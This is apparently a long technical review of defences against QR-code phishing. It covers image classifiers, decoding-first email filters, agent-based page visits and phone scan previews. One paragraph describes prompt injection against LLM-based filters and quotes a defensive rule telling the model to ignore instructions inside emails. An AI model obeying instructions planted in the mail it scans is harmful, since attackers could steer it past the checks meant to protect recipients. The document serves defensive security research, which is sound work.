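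Akram, Sood and Ul Hassan (2025), in *QRïS*, objected that a single pixel has no meaning of its own and that real codes come in many versions. They generated 400,000 codes, 200,000 from each of two public collections of addresses, and let the version vary with the address. They replaced the pixels with 24 features. Five describe the code's format: its version, error-correction level, mask, and numbers of small alignment squares and spare modules. The last two are redundant because the version determines them. The other 19 summarise the modules, for example by the share that are dark, how often the colour changes along a row, and how dense each quarter of the code is.

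Akram and colleagues trained and tested classifiers separately on each collection. XGBoost reached 83.18% accuracy on the first and 80.05% on the second. It reached 81.43% with only 20,000 codes from the first collection. Ten times as much data added less than two percentage points, so the choice of features probably limits accuracy more than the number of examples does.

Counted features have the advantage that a person can inspect them. In the paper's example, the phishing code has a higher version and a lower error-correction level than the legitimate one, and the team links both differences to long or disguised addresses. But the team's script set the error-correction levels when it generated the codes, so the level is not evidence of an attacker's habits. At best, it is another clue to the length of the address.

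### Stylised codes and a misprinted miss rate

The features in *QRïS* work only on plain black and white squares. The same group's *ALFA* applies the trained model to coloured and decorated codes. The software first works out which squares count as dark. It then tries the 40 QR versions, which are different grid sizes, until the format information it reads matches a valid pattern. A repair step called FAST corrects mistakes in the parts of the grid whose pattern is set by the QR standard, such as the corner squares.

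The team chose 100 addresses and made a stylised code from each, using 11 public QR generators. The results with the repair step were:

| Codes | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly | Could not be processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 phishing | 44 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 legitimate | 22 | 27 | 1 |

The paper gives the miss rate as 0.06%, but missing even one of the 50 phishing codes would make it 2%. Three misses out of 50 is 0.06 as a fraction, or 6%, so the percent sign is evidently a mistake. If the three codes that the software could not process also count as misses, the rate is 12%.

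The false alarms are a bigger problem. The model flagged 27 of the 50 legitimate codes, and 34 without the repair step. Of the 96 codes it could process, it labelled 71 as phishing, which helps to explain why it missed so few phishing codes. It classified 66 of the 100 codes correctly.

The team also tried a phone app on 20 of these codes, chosen from those its software could locate in a picture. The app caught nine of ten phishing codes and wrongly flagged four of ten legitimate ones. Six existing apps that check the decoded address flagged none of the legitimate codes, but five of the six caught half of the phishing codes or fewer. This counts in ALFA's favour, though ten phishing codes are too few to rank the apps.

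### A network trained on a million codes

Harb and colleagues built QRNet, a neural network that learns its own features. They used the 1,005,738 QR images in *CIC-Trap4Phish*, of which 57% are malicious, and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels. They first trained the network without labels to convert each image into a representation and rebuild the image from it. They then kept the part that produces the representation and trained it to separate malicious codes from harmless ones.

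On 150,861 test images, QRNet reached 90.5% accuracy, 93.2% precision, 90.0% recall and an AUC of 0.968. In a separate comparison on a balanced subset of 200,000 images, it reached 87.5%, against 85.6% for XGBoost, the best of twelve other models.

The strongest result for the approach comes from a second dataset of 200,000 codes, published by someone else. QRNet classified 92.4% of them correctly without retraining, so it had not merely memorised the first dataset. Oddly, it did better on this unfamiliar data than on its own test set. The second dataset may be easier. It may also share addresses with the first, since researchers often draw on the same public lists, and the paper describes no check for this.

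After further training on part of the second dataset, the model's accuracy on 30,000 held-out codes rose from 92.2% to 94.1%. False alarms fell from 1,494 to 566, but the published totals imply that missed phishing codes rose from 843 to 1,194, so the extra training also made the model less likely to flag codes.

### What the pattern contains

A program with fixed settings produces a QR code from its text and nothing else. Let T be the text, X the pattern and Y the label, phishing or harmless. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information, written I. Because the program computes X from T alone, the pattern cannot reveal more about the label than the text does:

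I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; T).

Decoding recovers T from X, so the inequality also holds in reverse and the two sides are equal. The best possible pattern classifier would therefore be exactly as good as the best possible text classifier. In practice, the pattern is harder to learn from because the mask, the zigzag layout and the error-correction bytes obscure the characters.

*CIC-Trap4Phish* compares classifying QR codes as images with classifying their addresses as text. A basic image network reached an F1 of 0.883, while four language models that read the addresses scored between 0.961 and 0.993. BERT-Tiny, a very small model among the four, scored 0.986. QRNet, an image classifier with a more elaborate design, scored 0.904 on the same collection, which closed only a small part of the gap. The comparison with QRNet is not exact because the numbers of addresses and the test sets differ somewhat.

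Trad and Chehab accept that a QR code doesn't "visually encode malicious intent". They say the models pick up statistical regularities in the patterns that different kinds of address produce.

The easiest pattern for a classifier to learn is probably the address's length. QR generators usually choose the smallest version that fits. At error-correction level M, version 2 holds up to 26 ordinary characters, version 3 up to 42 and version 4 up to 62. A version 3 code at that level therefore usually contains an address of 27 to 42 characters. After more training, QRNet could identify a code's version with 99.5% accuracy, so it can detect this clue. The code also stores the exact length in the modules just after the mode.

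Using one version for every address, as Trad and Chehab did, does not hide the address's length. At the lowest error-correction level, a version 13 code holds 428 bytes of data. A 60-character address takes up 63 of them, including the mode, length and end marker, and fixed padding fills the other 365, or 85%. A longer address leaves less padding, and a model can learn to detect the difference. The padding may also explain why most pixels contributed almost nothing to the team's predictions.

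Length is a risky clue because it can reflect how researchers collected the addresses. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, warns that some common lists of legitimate sites contain only domain names, while phishing lists contain complete addresses. A model can separate the two by length and get an inflated score, but it would do worse on real traffic, where legitimate links are often long too.

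Phishing codes can be larger or smaller than harmless ones. In the example from *QRïS*, the phishing code is larger. In QRNet's data, the most common image width was 198 pixels for malicious codes and 222 for harmless ones. These widths fit QR versions 2 and 3, drawn at six pixels per module with the usual blank border, so the typical malicious address in that dataset was probably shorter.

The malicious addresses in *CIC-Trap4Phish* also begin with HTTPS more often than the harmless ones, by 0.60 standard deviations. A model trained on this dataset could learn to treat HTTPS as a warning sign, contrary to the old advice that a secure connection suggests a safe site.

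QRNet may well use the start of the address. Harb and colleagues applied five methods for finding which parts of an image influence a prediction, and all five mainly highlighted the right and centre-right of the code. XGBoost, which used different features, relied on much the same area. The team concludes only that this region contains useful patterns.

The layout of a QR code may explain this, because the data begin in the bottom-right corner. In a version 2 code, the eight rightmost columns hold the mode, the length and the first twelve characters, which for https://example.com are "https://exam". The left side mostly holds error-correction bytes, which are hard to link to any one feature of the address because each depends on all of it. The models may therefore be using the length, the choice between HTTP and HTTPS, and the first few letters of the domain. A researcher could test this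 inference by changing only the start of an address and measuring how the score changes.

### Wi-Fi settings, app links and payments

Trad and Chehab wanted a method that would work for any payload, but they could test it only on web addresses because they had no other labelled examples. To label a Wi-Fi code as malicious, someone would have to try it with a real device or have access to a security company's private data. In the revised paper, they write that the study "does not empirically validate performance on non-URL payloads" and leave the question to future work.

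Akram and colleagues, *ALFA* and *CIC-Trap4Phish* (the source of QRNet's training data) also made all their QR codes from web addresses. The other public datasets that *CIC-Trap4Phish* reviews, including the *Dataset of 1000 Images of Malicious and Benign QR codes 2025* (2025), contain only such codes too.

Some later studies concern payment codes, but they don't fill the gap either. Harb and colleagues review a system for UPI, India's instant-payment network. The system's reported experiments mainly used 9,987 codes, all version 13. That description exactly matches Trad and Chehab's dataset, so the codes apparently contained web addresses rather than payment requests. A study of QRIS, Indonesia's payment standard, used a general list of phishing addresses, on the assumption that they had come from scanned codes.

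Another Indonesian team used 898 images of QRIS codes, some of which it had altered by hand, and evaluated the complete system on 130 samples. That system decodes the payment details and checks them along with the printed layout and the phone's location, so its results don't show how well classifiers work without decoding.

There is also good reason to doubt that a model trained on web addresses would work on Wi-Fi codes. A Wi-Fi code's text begins differently from a web address, so the part of the pattern that QRNet seems to rely on would be unlike anything in its training data, and its score would be as uninformative as a URL classifier's score for a network name.

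In some attacks, the QR code alone contains no evidence that any classifier could use, whether it examines the picture or the text. If a rogue Wi-Fi network has the same name and password as a café's real one, the codes for joining them store the same text, and they are identical if generated with the same QR settings. Telegram login codes differ only in their token, so they are just as hard to tell apart.

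Attackers might favour certain generators, colours or error-correction levels, which would be visible in the image of a QR code but not in its decoded text. The argument about mutual information assumes fixed settings, so it doesn't rule out this extra evidence. To look for it, researchers would need malicious and harmless codes collected from real emails or signs. The four studies used codes that researchers had generated themselves, which removes this evidence.

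### Decoding is not visiting

Trad and Chehab also argue that their approach is safer because existing methods often have to resolve the payload, which could expose a user or a security system to malicious content. *ALFA* likewise calls structural analysis the safest option.

This argument treats decoding and resolving as the same step, but only resolving contacts a server. A filter can decode a code and pass the address to a URL classifier that makes no network connection. Trad and Chehab criticise an Android scanner called QsecR for requiring resolution, but they also describe it as extracting static features of the address, which needs only the decoded text.

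Decoding a QR code still carries a small risk, because the decoder might have a security flaw or the app might open an address as soon as it has decoded it. An image classifier has a similar exposure to faulty software, since it also has to open a picture from an unknown sender. An app that opens addresses automatically is dangerous because of what it does after decoding, which its maker can change.

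The systems in *QRïS* and *ALFA* already do part of the decoding. They find the grid, read the format information and convert every module into a one or a zero. To finish, they would only need to remove the mask, put the bits in order and correct any errors. None of these remaining steps contacts the attacker, so skipping them adds no protection.

Harb and colleagues' data show that QR codes are usually easy to decode. They ran a standard decoder on 30,000 test images and QRNet's reconstructions of them to check that the reconstructions still worked. The decoder read 29,989 of the originals (99.96%). A filter could therefore have decoded nearly every code and run one of the more accurate text classifiers on the address. However, the images were clean and computer-generated, and a decoder would probably fail more often on photographs or on codes that attackers had altered.

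Because they do not visit the link, image classifiers and offline URL classifiers cannot detect when the owner of a shortened URL changes its destination.

### Speed, privacy and use on a phone

Speed is a better argument for skipping the decoder. Harb and colleagues cite a comparison on 1,000 codes in which image models gave faster predictions than models that decoded first. In *CIC-Trap4Phish*, the image network was slower, taking 284 seconds to make its predictions while the four text models took between 28 and 252 seconds. However, the text models started from the addresses, so their times leave out decoding. QRNet took 667 seconds for 150,861 images, about 4.4 milliseconds each. That is fast enough for many filters, but it doesn't show that QRNet is faster than decoding the same images.

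Akram and colleagues also argue that their method protects privacy because it never extracts the code's content. But their app sends a picture of the code to a server for analysis. Anyone who has the picture can decode it, so whoever runs the server could still read the address.

A model that ran entirely on the phone would avoid this. *ALFA* says in its introduction that its method can run this way, but its app also depends on a server and needs an internet connection. Harb and colleagues leave building a smaller QRNet for phones to future work. A compact URL classifier could also run on a phone, so even a working app would not by itself be a reason to classify the image instead of the URL.

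### False alarms when most codes are harmless

QRNet's precision of 93% depends on a test set in which most codes are malicious. Out of every 1,000 test codes, about 572 were malicious and 428 harmless. The model caught 515 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged about 37 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 8.75%.

If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and s the share of codes that are malicious, then

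precision = r·s / (r·s + f·(1 − s)).

Unit 42 detects more than 11,000 malicious QR codes a day, about 15% of the codes it finds on web pages. If 15% of 10,000 codes were malicious, QRNet would catch 1,350 of the 1,500 malicious codes and raise about 744 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, would be 64%. If only 1% were malicious, which is the share of incoming mail that Ismail and colleagues estimate is phishing, QRNet would catch 90 of 100 and raise about 866 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 9%.

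The same calculation gives lower figures for the other systems. The false-positive rates below follow from each study's published results, and codes that ALFA could not process count as not flagged.

| Study | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 15% are malicious | Precision if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trad and Chehab, LightGBM with all pixels | 80% | 15% | 49% | 5% |
| Akram and colleagues, XGBoost on the first collection | 88% | 21% | 42% | 4% |
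| *ALFA*, with the repair step | 88% | 54% | 22% | 2% |
| Harb and colleagues, QRNet | 90% | 8.75% | 64% | 9% |

These figures assume that recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same on real codes, which is optimistic for models trained on generated ones. ALFA's rates are also uncertain because each comes from only 50 codes.

A higher threshold would reduce false positives but also lower recall somewhat. If 1% of codes are malicious, half of QRNet's warnings would be correct only if its false-positive rate fell to about 0.9%, roughly a tenth of the present rate, with no loss of recall.

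A filter could tolerate more mistakes from an image classifier if it combined the classifier's score with other evidence, instead of blocking codes on the score alone. But the image score may add little if the filter has already decoded the code and scored the address, because both scores come from the same text.

### Blurred, shrunken and damaged codes

The remaining argument for image classifiers is that they might still recognise a suspicious pattern in a QR code that is too blurred or damaged to decode.

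Harb and colleagues tested QRNet under 27 kinds of distortion without retraining it. It performed well under random noise, heavy JPEG compression and moderate changes in brightness, but much worse under blur and shrinking. The table below shows some of the results, with false-positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Condition | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
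| Original image | 90.0% | 8.7% | 0.968 |
| Strong JPEG compression (quality 30) | 90.1% | 8.7% | 0.968 |
| Shrunk to 192 pixels and enlarged again | 96.5% | 34% | 0.955 |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels and enlarged again | 100% | Almost 100% | 0.927 |
| Blur, radius 0.8 | 96.1% | 27% | 0.962 |
| Blur, radius 1.0 | 99.7% | 81% | 0.949 |
| Blur, radius 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 0.863 |
| White square over 20% of the image | 91.4% | 33% | 0.904 |

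Recall rose on the blurred images only because the model flagged almost every code as malicious. At a blur radius of 2.0, it flagged all of them. Even shrinking an image from 224 pixels to 192 and enlarging it again, which email and messaging software might easily do, roughly quadrupled the false-positive rate. If 1% of codes were malicious, precision on these resized images would be about 3%.

The AUC falls much less than the other results. At a blur radius of 1.0 it is 0.949, so the model still ranks most malicious codes above harmless ones, but nearly all the scores are now above the threshold. Adjusting the threshold to the measured blur might recover much of the lost accuracy. Training on distorted images, which the team did not do, might also help.

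Harb and colleagues attribute the failures to the loss of sharp edges between modules, but they don't explain why a blurred code should look malicious instead of harmless. One possible cause is that the images were resized to 224 pixels before training. The most common width was 198 pixels for malicious codes and 222 for harmless ones, and enlarging the smaller images softens their edges more. QRNet may have learned to associate soft edges with phishing. Nobody has tested this, but training on images drawn at 224 pixels would show whether the resizing matters.

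The distortion tests also leave out the most useful comparison, which is how many of the same distorted images a decoder could still read. QR codes include error correction so that damaged codes can still be read, and a successful decode recovers the full text. If a code is too damaged for any decoder, the victim's phone probably can't read it either, so the attack would fail.

An image classifier would be most valuable for QR codes that a phone can read but the filter's decoder cannot, such as codes drawn with text characters or split across several images. But the classifier also needs a complete image of the code. The filter has to render the email to get one, and an ordinary decoder can then often read the code too.

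Classifying without decoding is more promising for stylised codes, since decoration can make a decoder fail on a code that a phone can still read. *ALFA*, the only one of the four systems built for stylised codes, failed to process four of its 100 codes and flagged more than half of the legitimate ones. Harb and colleagues have not yet tested QRNet on coloured or stylised codes.

A filter could also treat any code it cannot read as suspicious. In Harb and colleagues' test, the decoder failed to read 11 codes, and all of them were malicious. That sample is far too small to rely on, and in real email the rule would also flag badly printed or heavily decorated codes from honest senders.

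## Decoding first: extracting and routing every kind of payload

A filter can decode a QR code instead of judging it by its pattern. A decoding-first filter extracts every payload it can find in a message, works out what each one would do, and routes it to a check that suits its type. A decoded web address can go to the filter's existing URL classifier, but phone numbers, payment requests and app links need their own checks.

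### One message, step by step

Suppose an email has one line of text, a PDF invoice and a calendar file. The PDF contains a phone number and a QR code that stores a web address.

The filter first renders the message without running anything harmful. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that disables scripts and trackers in the email's HTML, stops the email from contacting any server, and then takes a screenshot.

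The filter needs an email's underlying code as well as a picture of the rendered email. Park and colleagues show an email whose HTML had invisible digits scattered through a button's label. A program searching the code for suspicious words could miss the label, which looked normal in the picture. But the address behind the button was only in the code.

Next, the filter opens each attachment and anything nested inside it. From the PDF it collects the text, the link addresses and a picture of each page, and it searches the pictures for QR codes and decodes them. It then identifies each payload's type, usually from how the text begins, and chooses a check. One possible set of routes is:

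| Payload | Suitable check | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | URL classifier, then a visit and a page classifier | Whether the page will change later |
| Address of a file | Malware scan in a sandbox | Whether the file behaves differently on a real device |
| Sign-in or device-linking link | Identify the requested action and compare it with the message | Who started the request |
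| Phone number | Compare it with reported numbers and the named company's real ones | Who answers a new number |
| Payment request | Compare the recipient with the organisation named in the message | Whether an unfamiliar recipient is honest |
| Wi-Fi settings | Ask whether this sender has a reason to send them | Who runs the network |
| Contact card, pre-written message or calendar entry | Separate the fields and route each one | Whether the story in the text is true |

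In the example, the filter sends the address to the URL classifier and the phone number to a separate check. It splits the calendar file into fields and repeats the process for any number or address it finds there. It should also record where each payload came from, because a phone number means something different in a signature than in an invoice that threatens a charge.

### What attachments add

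Park and colleagues' collection suggests how much a filter can gain by opening attachments. In 79% of the emails with a PDF, the PDF contained a request that the message text did not. Only 5.8% of the PDFs asked the reader to open a web address, while 83.8% asked for offline contact, and 92% of those contained a phone number. A filter that extracted only web addresses from the PDFs would therefore have missed what most of them asked for.

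The PDFs contained 44,344 different phone numbers, and the ten most common appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that had a phone number. So many numbers would be hard to blocklist, but the scammers' stories varied much less, and 52% of the PDFs that impersonated a company used PayPal's name. Comparing the number in these PDFs with PayPal's real contact details could catch them even if nobody had reported the number before.

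Microsoft's data suggest different priorities, since nearly all the attachment-based attacks it detected from April to June 2026 aimed to steal sign-in details. The two collections come from different sources, so it makes sense for an organisation to examine its own mail before deciding which checks to build first.

Images can also contain the request. In 82,137 emails with an image, the text contained no request, but in 55% of these a pictured document or advertisement did. QR codes were the main content of 1,288 of the 272,124 images, about 0.5%. This probably understates how common they were, because the team gave each image a single role, so a pictured letter with a QR code in it could count as a document. The figure also excludes codes inside PDFs.

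Calendar files rarely add a new phone number, but they more often add a new web address. Of the 14,588 calendar files with a web address, about one in six had one that did not appear in the message text.

### Filters already in use

ESET's decoding layer sends the web addresses it finds to three engines, which look for phishing, malware and spam. According to WeLiveSecurity, the product then blocks harmful addresses and flags or deletes the email. The published description covers only web addresses, so it is unclear what the product does with a decoded phone number or Wi-Fi settings.

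In 2024, Cloudflare described its method as two separate tasks, finding and decoding QR codes and analysing what they contain. Searching every image thoroughly would take too much computing power, so Cloudflare uses rules to determine when and where to run its image-recognition models. It uses other models to identify messages that might contain a hard-to-find code, based on the sender, domain and wording. It also tries to open encrypted files. Cloudflare was processing thousands of QR codes a day at the time, but gave no detection rate.

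Microsoft counts QR attacks in PDFs, Word files and message bodies separately, which implies that its filter can decode QR codes in all three. Mimecast also decodes them in attachments. APWG (2025) reports that Mimecast found 635,672 unique malicious codes from April to June 2025, after more than 1.7 million in the previous six months.

These are the companies' own figures. They show that filters can decode QR codes on a large scale, but not how many codes the decoders missed or how many legitimate emails the filters blocked.

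Unit 42 calls for separate detection techniques for three kinds of QR content: ordinary web addresses, app links, and other data such as plain text. Ordinary addresses may themselves need more than one route, because some lead to a file instead of a page. Unit 42 recorded 59,000 detections of web pages that used QR codes to distribute Android apps outside app stores. The pages led to 1,457 different app files, which a page classifier can't examine. Unit 42 has not published results for a system that handles all three kinds of content.

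### Research on several file types

The widest public dataset is *CIC-Trap4Phish*, which covers Word, Excel, PDF and HTML files as well as QR codes. Each of the four file types has 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless samples. The researchers trained three standard models on 70% of the files and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best F1 for each input.

| Input | Source of the harmless samples | Best F1 |
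|---|---|---|
| Word files | Web text saved as Word documents | 1.000 |
| Excel files | Spreadsheets generated by a script | 0.9997 |
| PDFs | An earlier malware dataset | 0.996 |
| HTML files | Web pages from Google and PhishTank, a phishing database | 0.939 |
| QR codes as images | Codes generated from web addresses | 0.883 |
| The addresses as text | Published address lists | 0.993 |

The perfect score for Word files is suspicious because a model could separate the malicious files from the harmless ones by traces of the software that produced them. The malicious files came from MalwareBazaar, a collection of real malware, while the team made the harmless ones by saving web text in a single format. The Excel files have the same problem, since none of the harmless ones came from real office work. The HTML score is lower but more believable, because both groups contain real web pages.

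The document models are also aimed more at malware than at phishing. The ten features for Word files include macros (small programs inside a document), embedded objects and file size. None of them records where a link leads or whether the file contains a QR code. The Word model might therefore miss the personalised tax forms with QR codes that Microsoft found in February 2026.

The dataset doesn't test extraction either. Its QR codes are separate image files, so a researcher can't use them to measure how often a filter finds a code on the third page of a PDF. Apart from web addresses, its only harmful content is what the malicious documents contain, such as macros.

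Anyone who uses the text data should also check that it is complete. The paper reports 1,072,659 addresses, but the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC-Trap4Phish 2025 Dataset* page lists 1,048,576. That is exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold, so a spreadsheet program may have cut off the rest.

### Detectors for decoded QR addresses

Several teams have built classifiers specifically for addresses from QR codes, and Harb and colleagues review some of them. MultiPhishNet analyses the address word by word and character by character, and combines this with the HTML of the page in several languages, so it can work only if the page is still online. Almousa and Alsuhibany (2026) instead retrain their classifier periodically on newly reported malicious addresses.

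Tian and Zhu (2026) also update their model with recent phishing data, though they tested only one update. Their study is unusual because it includes rotated, blurred and noisy QR codes. These images test the decoder and the classifier together, which is closer to a filter's actual task than a test on a clean list of addresses.

Harb and colleagues consider the need for decoding a weakness of these systems, although decoding rarely failed in their experiment with clean images. A more serious limitation for a decoding-first filter is that all these classifiers are designed for web addresses.

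The main exception in the review is the Indonesian system by Saputra, Kesiman and Sunarya (2026), which decodes payment details. It relies on rules for one national format, so a filter would need different rules for each payment system.

### Models that read the rendered message

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can help with extraction. In TraceScope, the model receives a screenshot of the email and a numbered list of the links in its code, then picks the link that the sender most wants the recipient to open. It is more likely to pick a large button in the middle of the message than an unsubscribe link at the bottom, while a program that only matches patterns would treat both simply as addresses.

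Zhang and colleagues did not test this step. Their experiments start from web addresses, so it isn't known how often the model picks the right link. In their design, the model chooses from links in the email's code, and the paper describes no separate route for QR codes or phone numbers.

Park and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can identify other payloads. GPT-5.1 identified the requested action in images (F1 0.975) and PDFs (F1 0.989) almost as well as in message text. The possible actions included phoning, replying and paying in cryptocurrency, so this is one of the few studies here that cover much more than web addresses. But every email in the collection was phishing, so the scores don't measure whether the model could tell a fake invoice from a real one.

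*Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025) tested several models on that judgement, with emails in both text and image form. Without any training examples, GPT-5 identified 84% of the emails in one test set but only 28.5% in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified at least 99% in all three sets. Both models are now old. In every result, accuracy and the share of missed attacks add up to 100%, so the sets apparently contained only phishing, and a model that called every email phishing would have scored 100%.

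If a model reads the whole message, an attacker can also use the message to give it instructions. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models of that time were more than 90% accurate but vulnerable to prompt injection and to attacks that use several languages. Park and colleagues told their model to treat everything in an email as evidence and to ignore any instructions in it. A filter can also limit the damage by using the model to identify payloads and separate checks to decide whether they are safe.

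### Pages behind a CAPTCHA

Even a filter that extracts an address correctly may fail to reach the page. Microsoft describes a campaign of 14 to 16 April 2026 that targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organisations. The emails claimed that the recipient was under review for misconduct, and a PDF contained a link to the supposed case file.

The link led to a page with a CAPTCHA. After solving it, the victim had to enter an email address and then solve a second CAPTCHA by choosing images. The victim then reached a site that led to a relayed Microsoft sign-in. This site differed for phones and computers. A filter that opened the PDF could have extracted the link easily, but an automated visit would probably have stopped at the first CAPTCHA. The domain belonged to the attackers, so the URL still provided useful evidence for a classifier.

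TraceScope tries to get further by acting like a recipient. An AI agent receives the email's text and a fictional identity, then clicks, scrolls and fills in forms using an ordinary browser in a sandbox. The system records the screen and network traffic. A second agent, which never accesses the live site, works through a checklist of attack techniques and must cite part of the recording for each finding.

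On 708 live addresses, 241 of them phishing, TraceScope had a precision of 94% and a recall of 78%. The best of three older page classifiers had a recall of 25%. TraceScope caught all 12 pages that asked for personal data or access to a cryptocurrency wallet instead of a password. But it caught only two of the 12 pages that had a CAPTCHA or a similar barrier, no more than Phishpedia did.

The agent made simple mistakes in some puzzles, such as reading 5 − 1 as 5 + 1 or typing 77 instead of adding 7 and 7. Newer models may avoid such errors, but that won't help if a site issues a new puzzle after every correct answer, as some did.

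The team also ran a two-week trial on addresses that security analysts had found suspicious. Of 71 live sites, 18 blocked an ordinary automated browser but opened normally for people. TraceScope caught 30 of the 46 phishing sites and wrongly flagged two of the 25 harmless ones.

The published percentages imply that 12 of the 18 blocked sites were phishing and six were harmless. TraceScope caught seven of the 12, so a more realistic browser helps. The six harmless sites also explain why the three older classifiers' precision falls to between 33% and 45% when the blocked sites are included. Each classifier gains six false alarms, one for every harmless site it couldn't open. The test apparently counted a failed visit as a wrong answer whether the site was phishing or harmless, so the fall in precision is weak evidence of how these classifiers judge pages.

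### Computing time and app links

Each visit by TraceScope's agent can last up to 60 seconds and costs about $0.20. The analysis adds a median of $0.04, but the most expensive 1% of cases cost at least $1.73 in total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a two-minute review by a human analyst costs $1.33, so the system is good value for suspicious messages.

Checking all mail this way would be far too expensive. An organisation that receives 100,000 links a day would pay about $24,000 a day at the median cost, and more in practice because difficult cases raise the average. If cheaper checks first narrowed the links to the most suspicious 1%, the cost would be about $240 a day. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, a 2025 survey, also identifies the cost of processing images as a drawback of these models.

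App links take even more resources to check, since the filter needs a phone environment with the right app. TraceScope doesn't follow them, because its agent is instructed to refuse when a site asks to open an application. A less demanding option is to recognise the requested action without carrying it out. Unit 42 found three kinds of Telegram link, and a filter that can distinguish them can detect login requests. It can then treat a login link from an unfamiliar sender as suspicious, although the link still doesn't reveal who requested the login.

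### Privacy and false alarms

A filter that reads everything also reads medical letters, contracts and payslips. Before sending emails to OpenAI, Park and colleagues removed the recipients' addresses and other identifying details that the reporting process had added. OpenAI says it does not train on such data by default, but it may keep the data for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Removing personal details would be harder in a working filter, because most of the mail it handles is genuine and the details are part of the text.

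Running a smaller model on the organisation's own computers would keep the mail private. The two small models that Park and colleagues tested had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.86 for identifying the requested action, compared with 0.99 for GPT-5.1. The small models are old, so the gap may now be smaller.

Visiting an address to resolve it creates a different privacy problem. If the address contains a code for a particular recipient, the sender can learn from the visit that the message arrived. Decoding alone does not reveal this, which is another reason to visit only the addresses that need resolving.

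More checks can also mean more false alarms. If a message has n harmless payloads, each check wrongly flags a share f of them, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each payload check has a false-positive rate of 1%, a message with five payloads has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. A filter that starts reading attachments may therefore need stricter thresholds for each check than it used for links alone.

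A rule against all QR codes would be simple but would block useful mail. Cloudflare notes that Microsoft uses codes to set up its authentication app and to help people join Teams on a phone, while DocuSign uses them for downloading its app. The purpose of a message helps distinguish these uses from imitations. DocuSign doesn't put its download code in signature requests, and Teams doesn't use QR codes for voicemail. A filter that used these facts could flag a Teams voicemail notice containing a QR code before visiting the address.

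### When the filter cannot read a payload

Some content will remain unreadable, and the filter needs a rule for it. If the filter counts a missing score as zero, it effectively delivers the message. The main alternatives are to block the message or deliver it with a warning.

| Rule | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Block or quarantine | Stops the attack even if nobody understands it | Delays honest mail and creates work for staff |
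| Deliver with a warning | Lets the recipient use knowledge that the filter lacks | Fails if the recipient believes the attacker's story |
| Deliver and check again later | Causes no delay | Leaves time for the attack to succeed |

The choice depends on how often unreadable content is malicious. Let s be that share, H the harm from delivering an attack and C the cost of blocking an honest message. Blocking is better than delivering without a warning if

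s·H > (1 − s)·C, or s > C / (C + H).

If letting an attack through does 50 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate message, blocking unreadable messages makes sense once more than about 2% of them are malicious. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, two thirds of the sites that blocked an automated browser were phishing. But analysts had already picked those addresses as suspicious, so the share in ordinary mail would be much lower. Many legitimate sites also use CAPTCHAs.

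One rule for everything would therefore be crude. For a page behind a CAPTCHA, the filter can still score the address, the sender and the message, as Cloudflare does. If they look ordinary, it can reasonably deliver the message and check again later. A QR code that the filter can locate but not decode is more suspicious, since the sender presumably meant somebody to scan it. The filter could try again with a sharper picture and, if that fails, remove the image and deliver the rest of the message.

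Password-protected files fall between these cases, because accountants and hospitals have good reasons to send them. The filter could hold the file until the recipient confirms that they expected it. This works better if the recipient calls the sender on a known phone number, since an attacker could falsely confirm by email.

Decoded text of an unfamiliar type is easier to handle. The filter has no suitable check for it, but can still show the text to the recipient or an analyst and withhold anything that would start an action in an app.

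Microsoft's filter can also use a feature called zero-hour auto purge to remove a message after delivery when new evidence arrives. This helps when a page turns malicious overnight, but it can't undo a scan the recipient has already made. An attacker who registers a device within ten minutes, as some customers of EvilTokens did, may have lasting access before the filter removes the email.

No published trial appears to compare blocking, warning and delivering for unreadable content. An organisation could run one on its own mail by recording every item the filter fails to read and having analysts safely open a random sample. It could then estimate s for each type of content and set a threshold based on its own costs.

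## Checks on the phone at the moment of scanning

An email filter may deliver a QR code it could not read, and it never receives codes on stickers or posters. In both cases, the phone and its user make the last check. The phone is less likely than a filter to miss the payload, because it must decode it before acting on it. Protection then depends on how the phone presents the decoded text and whether the user reads it.

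### What the phone shows before it acts

A phone's camera normally previews a web address and opens it only after the user taps. Mossano, Veit and colleagues (2026) reproduced the previews of an iPhone with iOS 17 and a Samsung phone with Android 13 in *Development, Evaluation, and Implementation of SEQR*. For https://shop.example.com/sale, the iPhone would show only "shop.example.com", while the Samsung phone would show the full address. Later updates may have changed either preview.

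The registrable domain, example.com, is the most important part of the address because it identifies who controls the site. Its owner can put almost any words before or after it, including the name of a bank. The Samsung preview therefore shows more text but makes the domain harder to find. The team also tried ten popular scanning apps, five from each app store. Nine showed the full address, and none assessed the risk.

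Some scanners open the address without showing it first, so RPTU's *Fraud with QR codes Quishing* advises people to turn off automatic opening if they can. A preview can also be wrong. The Hacker News describes an old flaw in the iPhone camera that could make the preview show one site while the phone opened another.

Other payloads produce other prompts, and these may leave out what the user most needs to know.

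| Payload | What the phone offers | What the user still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | To open it, after showing the domain or full address | Whether an unfamiliar domain is honest |
| Wi-Fi settings | To join the network | Who runs the network |
| Contact card | To save the contact | Whether the details really belong to the person named |
| Payment request | To pay, in an app with the recipient filled in | Whether the recipient is the right one |
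| App link | To open a screen or action in the app | Who started a sign-in request |

A more detailed prompt would not always help. A Wi-Fi code contains nothing that identifies the owner of the equipment, so the prompt could not show it. If a sign-in link looks like a web address, the preview shows the app maker's real domain even when an attacker made the sign-in request.

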